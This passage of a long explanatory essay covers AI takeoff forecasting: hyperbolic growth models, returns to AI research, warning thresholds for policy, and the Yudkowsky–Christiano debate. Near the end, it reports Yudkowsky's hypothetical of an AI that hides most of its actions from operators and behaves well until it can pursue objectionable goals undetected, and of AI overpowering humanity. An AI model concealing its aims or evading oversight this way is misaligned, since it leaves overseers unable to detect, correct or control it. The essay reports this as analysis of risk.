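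Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, explains the long acceleration without a hyperbola. In Hanson's preferred model, the economy has grown in three modes, each exponential at its own rate. Output doubled every 224,000 years under hunting and every 909 years under farming, and doubles every 6.3 years once industry fully takes over. The model's average error was 1.7%, against 10% for the best hyperbola, whose predicted output went to infinity in 2004. But the model has eight adjustable numbers and a simple hyperbola has at most three, which gave the model a large advantage in fitting the data.

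If a fourth mode sped up growth as much as the earlier ones did, world output would double every one to two and a half weeks. Hanson's method for dating that mode is less convincing, because it implies that the mode would have begun in 1976 or 1996 if industry had lasted for as many doublings as hunting or farming did.

### Can ancient data support a curve?

Ben Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) challenges the data behind the long hyperbola. The economist Michael Kremer used a well-known set of population estimates, and Garfinkel traced the figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC to a single speculative paragraph in a much older book. Garfinkel's own regression on the population data up to 1700 gave a confidence interval for e of roughly −0.2 to 0.5, which is compatible with plain exponential growth. He puts little weight on this result because the data are so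 poor.

Garfinkel thinks a one-off transition around the Industrial Revolution fits the evidence at least as well as a hyperbola. Nomadic foragers could not accumulate much capital. Farming societies got most of their energy from plants and muscles, and did almost no organised research. If industry removed several of these limits within a few centuries, the growth rate could have risen to a new level and stayed there.

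Newer population data support part of this. When e is 1, a graph of one divided by population is a straight line that reaches zero at the blow-up date. *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025) finds such a line only from about 1700 to 2000, with a blow-up date of 2030. The speed of population growth roughly quadrupled around 1693. Yakovenko, in *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*, describes growth before then as exponential at first, with population multiplying by about 2.7 every 3,000 years. A hyperbola that holds for 300 years is much weaker evidence for a general law of growth than one that holds for 12,000.

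Christiano, who expects AI to continue a long acceleration, accepted in a debate with Garfinkel that the ancient data are poor, and showed how much depends on them. If population grew fivefold between year 0 and 1700 and had always grown at that rate, it would have grown 13,000-fold in the previous 10,000 years. It grew far less than that, so growth must have sped up. But if population only doubled between year 0 and 1500, the same calculation gives about 100-fold growth, which is plausible, so it no longer provides evidence of an early acceleration. Historians' estimates for year 0 could easily be wrong by enough to change the conclusion.

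Christiano still prefers continuous acceleration, because separate modes need more parameters and fit the data after 1500 poorly. Garfinkel replies that a transition lasting a few centuries need not look like a neat sum of exponentials. In the discussion of *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Roodman adds that rejecting e = 1 doesn't rule out a blow-up, since any positive e leads to one. He is open to growth accelerating in episodes, but points out that Hanson's modes would also converge on a finite date if each new mode kept arriving sooner and growing faster.

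Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* calls the past data a reasonable but ambiguous fit to accelerating growth, which seems about right. History gives good reason to doubt that growth must stay at today's rate, but the slowdown since the 1970s shows that a feedback loop can weaken when one of its links does. History also doesn't give an exponent that anyone should use to predict when an AI explosion would happen, so a forecast for AI needs evidence about AI research itself.

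### When AI does the research

The AI version starts from a standard economic model of research, which Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply to AI:

dA/dt = L^λ × A^(1−β)

A is now algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when developers can reach the same capability with half the computing power. L is research effort. The exponent λ measures how much adding effort helps, and is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find as A rises.

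With a fixed number of human researchers, the growth rate is L^λ × A^(−β), which falls as A rises if β is positive. Economists find this pattern in fields from agriculture to semiconductors, where steady progress has required more and more researchers.

Now suppose that AI does all the research, on a fixed stock of chips. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can do twice as much research, so L rises in proportion to A. Putting A in place of L gives, apart from a constant:

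dA/dt = A^λ × A^(1−β) = A^(1+λ−β)

The growth rate is therefore proportional to A^(λ−β), which is the hyperbolic equation again with e = λ − β. Progress accelerates if the returns to extra effort exceed the rising difficulty of ideas. Economists usually express this balance as a ratio, r = λ/β, called the returns to research. Progress slows if r is below 1, continues at the same rate if r is 1, and accelerates if r is above 1.

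This loop could run much faster than the one between people and ideas, because developers can put a better model to work almost immediately. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) also write in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that once AI can do expert-level research at about today's running costs, the chips of a single leading developer could support the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. Such companies now employ thousands.

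### Estimates of the exponent

A rough estimate of r needs only two growth rates. If A grows at a constant rate, the benefit of growing effort must exactly offset the rising difficulty of ideas. So λ times the growth rate of effort equals β times the growth rate of efficiency, and:

r = growth rate of efficiency / growth rate of research effort

Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of growth in research inputs and of algorithmic progress. Staff numbers at leading AI companies have grown two- to threefold a year, and the world's stock of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year. For pretraining alone, one estimate of algorithmic progress is threefold a year, and another is 1.5-fold at small scale and 2.5-fold at the scale of the leading models. For the whole development process, the estimates are 3.5-fold and tenfold. If research effort triples every year, and logarithms are used to convert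 these figures into growth rates, r is between 0.4 and 2.1. Its value depends almost entirely on which estimate of algorithmic progress is right.

Dividing growth rates may also give too high an answer. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) warns that this method probably overestimates r substantially for computer chess, the area with the best data. Its statistical estimates for five kinds of software are:

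| Area | Estimated r |
| --- | --- |
| Computer chess | 0.83 |
| Computer vision | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.5 to 3.7 |
| SAT solvers, which check whether logical conditions can all hold | 1.3 to 6.9 |
| Linear programming, a method for allocating resources | 0.2 to 3.1 |

The ranges are 90% intervals, and only the one for SAT solvers lies entirely above 1. The chess estimate is too uncertain to exclude 1. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, concludes that the returns could plausibly support hyperbolic growth but that the evidence isn't conclusive. Epoch AI's economic model of automation, *GATE* (2025), sets r to 1.25 by default. Chan and colleagues cite a more recent analysis by Ho and Whitfill, whose central estimates for three areas of AI research are between 1.2 and 1.9. Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed in that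 range after full automation and nothing else limited progress, AI progress would be ten times faster within about a year and a half.

However, r determines only whether progress accelerates. How quickly it accelerates depends on e, the difference between λ and β, and on the initial pace of progress. GATE's defaults are λ = 0.4 and β = 0.32, so e is only 0.08 and each doubling takes about 95% as long as the one before. If efficiency initially grows by 70% a year, as in GATE, the hyperbolic equation implies that progress becomes ten times faster after about 16 years. Raising r to 1.9 with the same λ and starting pace shortens this only to about seven years. For it to happen in a year and a half, extra effort must be more productive than in GATE, or progress must already be much faster when full automation begins.

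### Chips, experiments and the slowest step

The derivation above replaced L with A, which assumes that thinking is the only input to research. But AI researchers also need chips to run experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used only about 10% of its research computing power for final training runs and the rest for experiments. If progress requires a fixed ratio of experiments to ideas, millions of AI researchers would be waiting for the same chips.

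Whitfill and Wu, in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), used data on four leading AI companies from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how easily research labour can replace computing power. In their baseline model the two are strong substitutes, so a shortage of chips would not stop the acceleration. But this result may reverse if researchers need experiments at the scale of the largest models. Cunningham and colleagues regard the findings as inconclusive.

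Chan and colleagues also consider this unresolved. Researchers may learn little from small experiments about what works in the largest models, though they can already extrapolate some results from very small scales. Better AI researchers might find ways to extrapolate further, which would make the bottleneck less severe as AI improved.

Work that only people can do is another possible bottleneck. If people must still do a tenth of the work at their old speed, research can go at most ten times faster, however quickly AI does the rest. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes two effects of better technology: the same chips can do more AI research, and a smaller share of tasks needs a person. The paper treats research tasks as complements, so abundant AI labour on some tasks cannot easily make up for slow work on others. This makes the second effect crucial,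 and making a model cheaper to run does little to produce it.

When AI can improve only part of the work of building models, the result can be what Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. Suppose training a model requires two processes that each account for half the cost, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cuts that process's cost to almost nothing, overall efficiency only doubles. Progress could accelerate sharply for a while and then stall, even though the measured exponent was above the threshold during the spurt.

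The equation also assumes that every improvement feeds back immediately, but large training runs can take three months or more. When Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead changed their model to include the training needed to apply software improvements, very fast takeoffs became less likely. Developers can avoid some of the delay by improving an existing model after its main training run, but nobody knows how much they can improve it this way.

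These objections don't rule out acceleration, but they mean that the exponent can change as research becomes more automated, so an estimate based on human researchers may not apply to AI researchers. A hyperbola fitted with a constant e is therefore most doubtful in its final years, when it predicts the fastest growth.

### The threshold inside the smooth curve

The hyperbolic equation contains no jumps in A, but it does contain a threshold, at e = 0. This table shows the level for three slightly different exponents, starting from 1 with 10% growth:

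| Exponent e | Year 10 | Year 50 | Year 90 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −0.1 | 2.6 | 58 | 613 |
| 0 | 2.7 | 148 | 8,103 |
| 0.1 | 2.9 | 1,024 | 10 billion |

After ten years, the highest level is only 11% above the lowest. By year 90, it is 16 million times higher.

This threshold lies in the system of people, chips and AI models that does the research. A company could cross it by giving AI a larger share of the work, even if no model had suddenly gained a new ability. The crossing might be hard to notice, although people often compare it to the start of a nuclear chain reaction. With a fixed number of researchers and chips, the growth rate would stop falling and slowly begin to rise. In practice, companies keep adding both, so progress can speed up before the feedback loop is strong enough to sustain itself.

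Cunningham and colleagues estimate how close the feedback loop is to sustaining its own acceleration. Because AI does only part of the research today, they multiply r by how much research effort rises with AI capability and by how much capability rises with algorithmic efficiency. The loop sustains itself if the product is above 1. By their calibration, this requires each additional ECI point to raise research productivity by at least 15%. Engineers' reports of how much AI speeds up their work suggest a figure of about 9% since coding agents appeared, which is below the threshold but has been rising.

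Even if the loop crosses the threshold, acceleration may be confined to algorithms and other work where AI can quickly check its results. Cunningham and colleagues allow for the possibility that AI quickly gets better at improving algorithms while its broader usefulness grows no faster than before. A forecaster who correctly predicted hyperbolic growth in AI research could then still be wrong about its effects on the economy.

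AI companies could track the strength of the loop, unlike a date for infinite output. They would need to measure how fast their algorithms improve and how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI systems that do research. Outsiders have rough estimates of the spending on staff and experiments, but Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much computing power companies use to run those systems.

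## The case for naming thresholds in advance

A government that knew exactly how fast AI companies were improving their algorithms would still have to decide when to act. A model with an ECI of 155 is more capable than one with 150, but an official deciding whether to inspect an AI company or protect a power grid needs to know what people can do with the first model that they can't do with the second. Those who favour naming thresholds want to work this out before models reach the higher score, because afterwards there may be too little time to respond.

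In *Artificial Canaries*, Cremer and Whittlestone (2021) argued that existing research did little to help identify thresholds in advance. In surveys, experts estimated when AI would reach some distant milestone, but their answers didn't show why they disagreed, what would change their minds or what to watch for in the meantime. Other projects tracked current progress but didn't identify which parts of it mattered most for what might come later.

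In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) compare the problem to defence planning. Military planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. Sarma and colleagues also point out that a forecast of a 20% chance of some event is little use to officials who don't know whether anything they do would change that chance.

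### Working back from a consequence

Someone who wants to build a threshold can do it in four steps:

1. Name a consequence that would call for action, such as AI taking over most of the research at a leading AI company.
2. Work out which abilities AI would need for this, and what else would have to be in place, such as access to chips.
3. Choose a sign that someone could observe beforehand.
4. Set the sign early enough to leave time for a response.

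Governments already plan for other emergencies by working backwards from possible crises to the capabilities they would need. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) describes how the United States used 15 planning scenarios to derive a list of what the country must be able to do in a crisis. Britain regularly assesses 23 such capabilities. According to the paper, both countries still lack a set of scenarios for AI.

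The fourth step is where threshold forecasters need a trend. If a measure doubles every d months, the consequence arrives at level H and a response takes R months, the sign can be no higher than:

S = H / 2^(R/d)

Suppose the consequence arrives when AI has a time horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, and a government needs two years to respond. If the time horizon doubles every seven months, the government must start when the horizon reaches about 15 hours. If it doubles every four months, the government must start at 2.6 hours, which the best models had passed before 2026. A sign that gives plenty of warning on one trend can therefore come too late on another, even if everyone agrees on the time horizon at which AI becomes dangerous.

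### Canaries

Cremer and Whittlestone call their warning signs canaries, after the birds that miners used to detect bad air. To find them, experts first list milestones on the way to some event. Cremer and Whittlestone recommend asking machine-learning researchers about the limits of the methods they use every day, rather than directly about what human-level AI would require, which is outside their expertise. They also recommend asking psychologists which human abilities machines lack. Each limit then becomes a milestone.

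The experts then draw a map of the milestones, with an arrow from A to B if progress on A would allow further progress on B. A milestone is a canary if many arrows lead out of it, or if it is a bottleneck on the way to something important.

One of their examples is the use of AI to manipulate voters, where the threshold is defined by AI's effects. Forecasters would interview people who run online influence campaigns, because those people know what is holding them back. They might say that users stop chatting to a social media bot once they realise it is a bot. Language experts would then map the abilities that a more convincing bot needs, and might decide to watch progress in sentiment analysis, the detection of attitude or emotion in text.

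The other example is AI that performs as well as an average adult on the mental skills needed for economic work. Cremer and Whittlestone used interviews with 25 experts but drew the map themselves, so they offer it only as an illustration. They identified three candidates from it: representations that separate the different features of an input, flexible memory, and reasoning about things that aren't visible, such as intentions.

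It would be hard to tell when a model had reached some of these thresholds. Cremer and Whittlestone thought that the right representations would underpin mathematical reasoning, among other abilities. Models have since become very good at mathematics, but it is hard to say when their representations became good enough.

A map of thresholds can also lead regulators to watch for the wrong one. Cremer and Whittlestone expected flexible memory to help AI keep learning from new experience. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Kokotajlo agreed that current AI might be weak at this kind of learning, but wasn't sure that AI needed it to speed up AI research dramatically. If AI doesn't need it, a regulator waiting for better memory could miss the more urgent change, the speed-up in research.

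Cremer and Whittlestone acknowledge several other problems. Some canaries might lead to progress too rapid for anyone to respond to, and a good map might help developers decide what to build next. They still prefer an imperfect map to none, and would rather monitor a few false alarms than miss a real one. But they describe the method as a prototype, and their examples don't show that it gives accurate warnings.

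### Milestones for automated research

The AI Futures Project has defined its thresholds more precisely. Its model divides AI research into coding and research taste, which is skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. In the model, automating coding lets a company set up experiments faster, but the company then runs short of chips to run them, and better taste becomes the main source of progress.

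Three of the milestones are:

| Milestone | Meaning | Test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Automated Coder | An AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering | Using 5% of the company's computing power, AI can replace all the human coders without making the project slower than it would be with human coders and no AI |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | A company would rather rely on AI alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI | Using 1% of the company's computing power, AI has research taste as good as a staff whose members all match the company's top researcher. It must also be an Automated Coder |
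| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | AI equals or outperforms the leading human experts in almost every kind of mental work | With a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, AI could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States |

Each test imagines putting the AI into the present-day world, which stops the standard from shifting as the economy changes.

The milestones beyond human level are harder to check. For an AI to count as a Superintelligent AI Researcher, the gap between it and the company's top researcher must be twice the gap between the top researcher and the median one, measured in standard deviations. If the top researcher is three standard deviations above the median, the AI must be nine above it. No human population includes anyone that far above the median, so evaluators would have nobody to compare the AI with.

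Even the layoff test is hard to apply, because a company can both employ engineers and use AI, and will never have to choose between them. Forecasters therefore need a substitute they can measure. AI Futures Project first used the time horizon, but Kokotajlo didn't know whether the Automated Coder would require a time horizon of one month at an 80% success rate or one of 100 years. The second figure is 1,200 times the first, which amounts to more than three years of progress if the time horizon doubles every four months.

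The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo then lowered the requirement from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 was so impressive. If the doubling time stays the same, the lower requirement brings the milestone about six months closer.

In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues gave most weight to a different measure, coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes a company's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so they assume that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially:

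months to milestone = d × log₂((U* − 1) / (U − 1))

Kokotajlo estimated a present uplift (U) of 2, an uplift at the milestone (U*) of 20 and a doubling time (d) of 5 months, which gives about 21 months to the milestone. The group's full model instead implies a U* of 32, which gives about 25 months. Uncertainty about the threshold now changes the answer by only a few months.

The present uplift is much less certain. A METR study found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's employees estimated an average of 4, which may well be too high. With Kokotajlo's other estimates, starting at 4 gives about 13 months and starting at 1.04 gives about 44. Uplift is still an improvement on the time horizon, because better studies could measure today's uplift, but nobody can yet observe what time horizon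 an Automated Coder would have.

Concrete milestones also make it easier to check whether a forecaster was wrong. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the scenario's numerical predictions with events and estimated that real progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised this estimate to 75%.

### Indicators without automatic triggers

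Sarma and colleagues recommend watching several areas at once, each of which bears on a different disagreement about AI:

| Area | What to watch | What it would help to settle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reasoning | Scores on tests that models can't pass by memorising | Whether current methods are enough |
| AI research | The share of tasks that AI automates, and its contribution to new research directions | Whether AI could greatly speed up its own development |
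| Economic value | Productivity, and how deeply firms adopt AI | How long economic change takes to follow new abilities |
| Computing investment | Training costs, and whether larger training runs still bring gains | Whether scaling is reaching diminishing returns |
| Security | Tests of cyber, biological and autonomous abilities | Whether models can carry out dangerous operations as well as describe them |

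Sarma and colleagues warn against letting these indicators automatically trigger a response. Models have already passed professional exams and mastered benchmarks that researchers expected to last for years, but no single milestone led to a dramatic change in policy. They think this is partly because thresholds are hard to specify in advance, people dispute their significance when they arrive, and the right response depends on circumstances nobody can fully foresee.

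They want concrete triggers for reassessing plans. For example, if AI can complete several-week software projects on its own, or substantially automates more than half of AI research, officials should reconsider any plan that assumes slow progress. They would also tie different policies to different evidence. Security policy should change when a model demonstrates a dangerous ability, even if the developer hasn't released it. Help for workers can wait for measurable effects on jobs, provided governments have already built the programmes to deliver it.

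The mathematics indicator shows why automatic responses can go wrong. In an April 2026 report, Sarma and colleagues listed FrontierMath among the tests on which models were still well below experts. By September the best score was 94%. A trip wire tied to this benchmark would have gone off within five months, but a government could not have worked out what to do from the score alone.

Governments had mostly not agreed beforehand to do anything when AI passed a bar exam or became popular, so the failure of those milestones to change policy doesn't prove that trip wires can't work. A commitment to hold a review when AI crosses a threshold is a sensible compromise, though it will achieve little if officials can keep postponing the decision at each review.

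### Starting from the difficulty of the task

These methods still rely heavily on what AI can do now. Erdil (2025), a former Epoch AI researcher, argues in *What AI can currently do is not the story* that this works well for predicting progress on tasks AI can already do at a basic level, but badly for tasks it can't yet do at all. Erdil expects most of AI's future economic value to come from the second group.

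Past forecasters often assumed that future AI would be a better version of the AI they knew. In 2013, Frey and Osborne expected computers to do best at work whose rules a programmer could write down. Later in the decade, economists described AI as a machine for making cheap predictions. A 2016 table of AI's important abilities left out programming, mathematics, question answering and image generation.

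Erdil makes the same criticism of the economist Daron Acemoglu's 2024 estimate that AI would raise output by only about 0.7% over ten years. Acemoglu's calculation assumes, roughly, that language models can affect about 20% of tasks and that automation is worth the cost for 23% of those, or 4.6% of all tasks. Costs on these tasks fall by 15%, which raises their productivity by about 17.6%, so total productivity rises by about 0.8% (4.6% × 17.6%). Erdil finds this reasonable for improved language models, but thinks AI will learn to do many kinds of work that the calculation leaves out.

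For such work, Erdil starts from the human brain, which proves that a system with certain resources can do any mental task that people can do. Four things should be enough:

- about 10^15 calculations a second to run the system;
- about 10^24 calculations to train it, which is what the brain performs in its first billion seconds, or 30 years;
- a learning algorithm smaller than 100 megabytes, since it has to fit in the human genome, which a search like evolution could find with far fewer than 10^45 calculations;
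- as much training data as a person encounters in a lifetime.

Erdil thinks that for most tasks, developers already have everything they need except the algorithm. To estimate when they might find it, Erdil assumes the total number of calculations needed lies between what they have already used and 10^45, with each tenfold range equally likely. If they have used 10^30, 15 ranges are left. Erdil expects the total used to grow a thousandfold by 2030, which would cover three of them and give a 20% chance of finding the algorithm by then. Erdil halves this to 10% because the model might be wrong, then argues that the real probability is higher, since developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computing power.

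The estimate is a useful check on the view that human-level AI by 2030 is almost impossible, but it isn't precise. There is little reason to think each tenfold range is equally likely, and the expected growth in computing power is itself an extrapolation. Starting from the brain also doesn't always lead to early dates. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* notes that Cotra used a related method in 2020 to get a median of 2052 for AI with an impact like that of the industrial revolution, then moved the median to 2040 two years later.

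Erdil's reasoning is more convincing about the order in which AI will gain abilities. Human brains have very efficient algorithms for seeing and moving, but not for scientific reasoning. Science should therefore be easier for AI to match than its difficulty for people suggests, especially where data is plentiful. An influential study of language models had treated scientific skill as a reason to expect a job to resist automation, but AI's success in mathematics in 2026 fits Erdil's view better.

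### Do thresholds cause jumps?

Erdil expects many abilities to emerge suddenly over the next decade. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* instead assumes that general abilities will improve fairly smoothly as developers add computing power, data and research effort. It presents threshold effects as the most compelling argument against this assumption. For example, a model might gain many new abilities at once when it becomes able to reason coherently for long enough.

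Something like this happened with chain-of-thought prompting, in which users ask a model to work through a problem step by step. The technique helped only once models reached a certain size. But its average results improved smoothly with size, and the threshold was the size at which they overtook the results of asking for a direct answer.

Switching techniques needn't cause a jump in the score. If each technique's score follows a smooth curve, someone who always uses the better technique will switch where the curves cross. The two scores are equal there, so the switch changes the slope of the combined curve but not its level. In the terms used earlier, this is a trend break rather than a discontinuity.

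DeepMind's paper predicts that crossing thresholds will have minimal impact, because other technologies have thresholds too and yet rarely progress in large jumps. This is a good reason to doubt that a model's general abilities will jump, but a weaker reason to doubt that crossing a threshold will have large consequences. An ability that improves smoothly can still reach the level at which a company no longer needs human researchers, and the effects of that could be enormous.

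The paper accepts this for AI research. It expects a significant chance of a large jump in progress, plotted against time, if AI reaches expert level at machine-learning research. Progress could still be smooth when plotted against research effort, because effort would have shot up too. Developers would then also need AI to help with safety work, because without that help people would have too little time to keep up.

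DeepMind's plan can also work when some gains are sudden, provided those gains are rare, don't take a model from complete failure to reliable success in one step, and are confined to narrow abilities, so that the model's other weaknesses still limit the harm. The less predictable the gains are, the wider the safety margin has to be, which means setting the warning sign lower than the formula based on a steady trend would suggest.

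### Fuzzy levels and gradual crossings

Critics object that many proposed thresholds, of which artificial general intelligence is the best known, are too vague to use. Sarma and colleagues explain that AI's abilities are uneven, so a system that beats people in 80% of areas could be close to general intelligence or far from it, depending on what is left. They still consider a definition requiring expert performance at every task coherent. But it is a poor warning sign because AI could transform research or warfare long before meeting it.

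"Loss of control" has a similar problem. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, compared two definitions that large groups of experts had negotiated. The definitions differed on which outcomes counted and when to expect them. Stix and colleagues worry that this confusion will lead to false alarms and make real warnings harder to recognise.

Precise wording helps, but a precisely worded threshold can fail to match the danger it is meant to mark. "AI that makes human researchers obsolete" describes the danger well but is hard to measure. Replacing it with "a score of 90% on a research benchmark" would make measurement easy, but a model might reach that score without being much use in a laboratory, or speed up research greatly without reaching it. Companies have struggled with this too. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025)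 found only one numerical capability threshold in Anthropic's policy, with no indication of how the company would measure it.

Another objection is that AI will cross these thresholds bit by bit. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers, 17 of whom described a gradual path. AI would first speed up human researchers, then take over parts of their projects, and finally run whole research cycles alone. There might be no particular day when anyone could say that AI had automated research.

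Even when AI crosses a threshold gradually, the effect can be steep, because the work left to people limits the overall speed. Going from 90% to 95% automation of a company's coding raises the maximum speed-up from tenfold to twentyfold. A twentyfold speed-up is therefore a reasonable milestone, even though nothing special happens between 19 and 21.

Getting people to agree on such a level is harder. At the 2024 AI Seoul Summit, governments set out to define the point at which AI's risks would become severe without safeguards, but *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) finds that no universally accepted set of thresholds exists. The researchers Field and colleagues interviewed were split on whether regulators should set "red lines", limits that should trigger a major response, although almost all wanted more transparency.

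People can sometimes use a threshold that already has official standing. Stix and colleagues classify possible losses of control by how much harm they would cause and how hard they would be to stop. Their dividing line between minor and serious incidents is the amount of economic damage at which US agencies treat an event as national.

They also describe a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have, or could obtain, enough abilities, resources and permissions to cause a loss of control if something went wrong. This threshold depends partly on resources and permissions, so an organisation could cross it just by giving an existing model more access. Auditors could check those permissions without first agreeing on how to measure intelligence.

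Even a well-chosen sign could go unseen if AI companies keep their models secret. Of the 20 researchers who gave Field and colleagues a clear view, half expected companies to reserve models that can do AI research for internal use, and only a fifth expected a public release. Unless companies share their measurements, outsiders may learn that AI has crossed a threshold only when they see the consequences.

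## The case that thresholds exist but cannot be located in advance

Yudkowsky and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the non-profit he co-founded, expect AI to become able to overpower humanity at some point, perhaps while the world still looks fairly normal. Choosing a warning sign requires a rough idea of where that point is, but they think nobody has one and no graph can show when the point is near.

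AI's effects can cross a threshold even while the technology improves steadily. Astral Codex Ten describes an imaginary AI whose IQ triples every year, although people can measure it only vaguely. In the year its IQ rises from 5 to 15, a minor journal reports some progress on a benchmark. In the year its IQ rises from 66 to 200, the AI transforms society. Someone who later discovered the right measure would find that IQ had tripled in both years.

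Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated this online, after Yudkowsky wrote a running commentary on Christiano's *Takeoff speeds*. Christiano expected economic growth to speed up for years before AI became overwhelmingly powerful. Yudkowsky mainly expected the world economy to keep growing at about 5% a year until AI killed everyone within seconds.

### Precursors that change little

Christiano argues that change will be gradual because a slightly worse version of any powerful AI will come first and be almost as valuable. Yudkowsky accepts that the worse version will come first, but doubts that it will have much effect. He thinks an earlier system could contain 19 of the 20 necessary ideas and still achieve almost nothing. He points out that nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin that had 95% of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions.

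He also gives two reasons why AI's effects could be abrupt even if its abilities grow smoothly. One is regulation. He argued in 2021 that scientists could already design a vaccine in a day and that the rest of the delay was bureaucratic, so an AI that designed one in an hour would make little difference. Such barriers would keep useful but limited AI from changing economic growth much, but they would not stop an AI powerful enough to ignore the rules.

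The other reason is concealment. Suppose an AI has goals its operators would object to and can hide 95% of what it is doing. It has good reason to behave well, because the operators would probably catch it if it pursued those goals. Once it is sure it can hide everything, it can act on them. A small gain in ability would then cause a large change in behaviour, and records of the AI's earlier behaviour would contain no sign that the change was coming.

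Christiano replies that earlier systems could have done much the same thing as the decisive system, only more slowly. If an AI can improve itself to overwhelming power in a day, then an AI from years earlier could have done it in a month, and the earlier AI would have got there first. He also doubts that regulation could hold back factories, solar panels, robots and computer chips everywhere in the world.

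They also disagree about where surprises come from. Yudkowsky often cites AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players. Christiano thinks it was only a few years ahead of the trend, and that it got ahead because a large laboratory took over from individual programmers. He expects such leaps to become rare once companies are spending heavily on everything that looks promising. Yudkowsky answers that people in a field can spend huge sums and still neglect the approach that turns out to matter. His example is the Wright brothers, who spent a tiny part of what the world spent on developing vehicles.

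Events since 2021 look more like Christiano's description. He predicted poor coding assistants, then slightly better ones, until they were greatly speeding up programmers. That is roughly what happened, and AI companies' revenue grew rapidly. But Yudkowsky had also said that much better coding tools and a hundred-billion-dollar industry in AI companions could arrive before the end, so these developments don't count heavily against him. This frustrated Christiano, who thought Yudkowsky shouldn't say that events had vindicated his view unless he was willing to predict some of them.

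### The nuclear pile

Yudkowsky's best-known analogy is the nuclear pile, an early kind of reactor. When a neutron splits a uranium atom, the atom releases more neutrons, which can split other atoms. The multiplication factor k is the average number of neutrons in the next generation for each neutron in this one. After n generations, the number of neutrons is:

N = N₀ × k^n

A tiny difference in k decides whether the reaction fades or grows. Starting with 1,000 neutrons:

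| Generations | k = 0.999 | k = 1.001 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 368 | 2,717 |
| 10,000 | Fewer than one | About 22 million |

Christiano wrote that AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI that is great at it. Yudkowsky agrees, but thinks it might come only days before. He says that an almost-critical nuclear pile preceded the first critical one by only an hour. The threshold here is in the whole system that does AI research, and it resembles the value of the feedback exponent at which growth stops fading and starts accelerating.

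Christiano expects the feedback from AI speeding up AI research to be visible long before it becomes extreme. At some point, AI will double the speed of AI research. The next doubling might take six months and the one after that three. He argues that AI should overtake human researchers when it is about as fast as they are, and sees no reason for this to wait until AI can double its abilities in ten seconds. He would expect a sudden takeoff if people refused to use AI for research and then changed their minds. Yudkowsky doubts that "as fast as humans" has a precise meaning, and asks when in prehistory human intelligence was exactly as fast as evolution.

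The pile shows that a threshold can have enormous consequences, but its threshold can be located in advance. If a steady source feeds neutrons into a pile below the threshold, chain reactions multiply them by a factor of 1/(1 − k). This factor is 10 when k is 0.9, 100 when k is 0.99 and 1,000 when k is 0.999. A physicist who knows the formula can therefore anticipate the threshold by measuring the neutron output.

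AI researchers have a formula for their own feedback loop, but existing estimates of returns to research are too rough to show which side of the threshold the loop is on. Yudkowsky's pessimism about locating the threshold in advance is reasonable for now, but it would be much less reasonable if AI companies published better data.

### Apes and humans

Yudkowsky's other main analogy concerns a threshold in the mind. A chimpanzee has roughly four times as many neurons as a rhesus monkey, and a human roughly four times as many as a chimpanzee. The first increase made little difference to the world, while the second led to mathematics, nuclear weapons and spaceships.

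Evolution selected our ancestors for tasks such as chipping stone axes and outwitting each other, but the brains that resulted could also design a nuclear power plant. Natural selection adds genes slowly, so these brains can't have required very many new ones. Yudkowsky concludes that a modest change to a mind's design can greatly expand what it can do, and that AI developers might stumble on such a change too.

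It also happened quickly by evolution's standards. The roughly seven million years since humans and chimpanzees diverged are a small fraction of the roughly 500 million years of animal evolution. Astral Codex Ten calculates that the same fraction of AI's history since 1955 would be about a year, though it calls the comparison very forced.

Christiano replies that evolution never selected for engineering, but AI developers do select for usefulness, so if generality is useful, they should find a weak form of it early and then improve it.

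Yudkowsky thinks this is plausible, and even expects the first general AI to be simpler than a chimpanzee's brain. But Christiano's forecast also requires an AI general enough to double the world economy over four years, during which nobody builds one general enough to take over. Yudkowsky sees no reason why AI should stay between those two levels of generality for so long.

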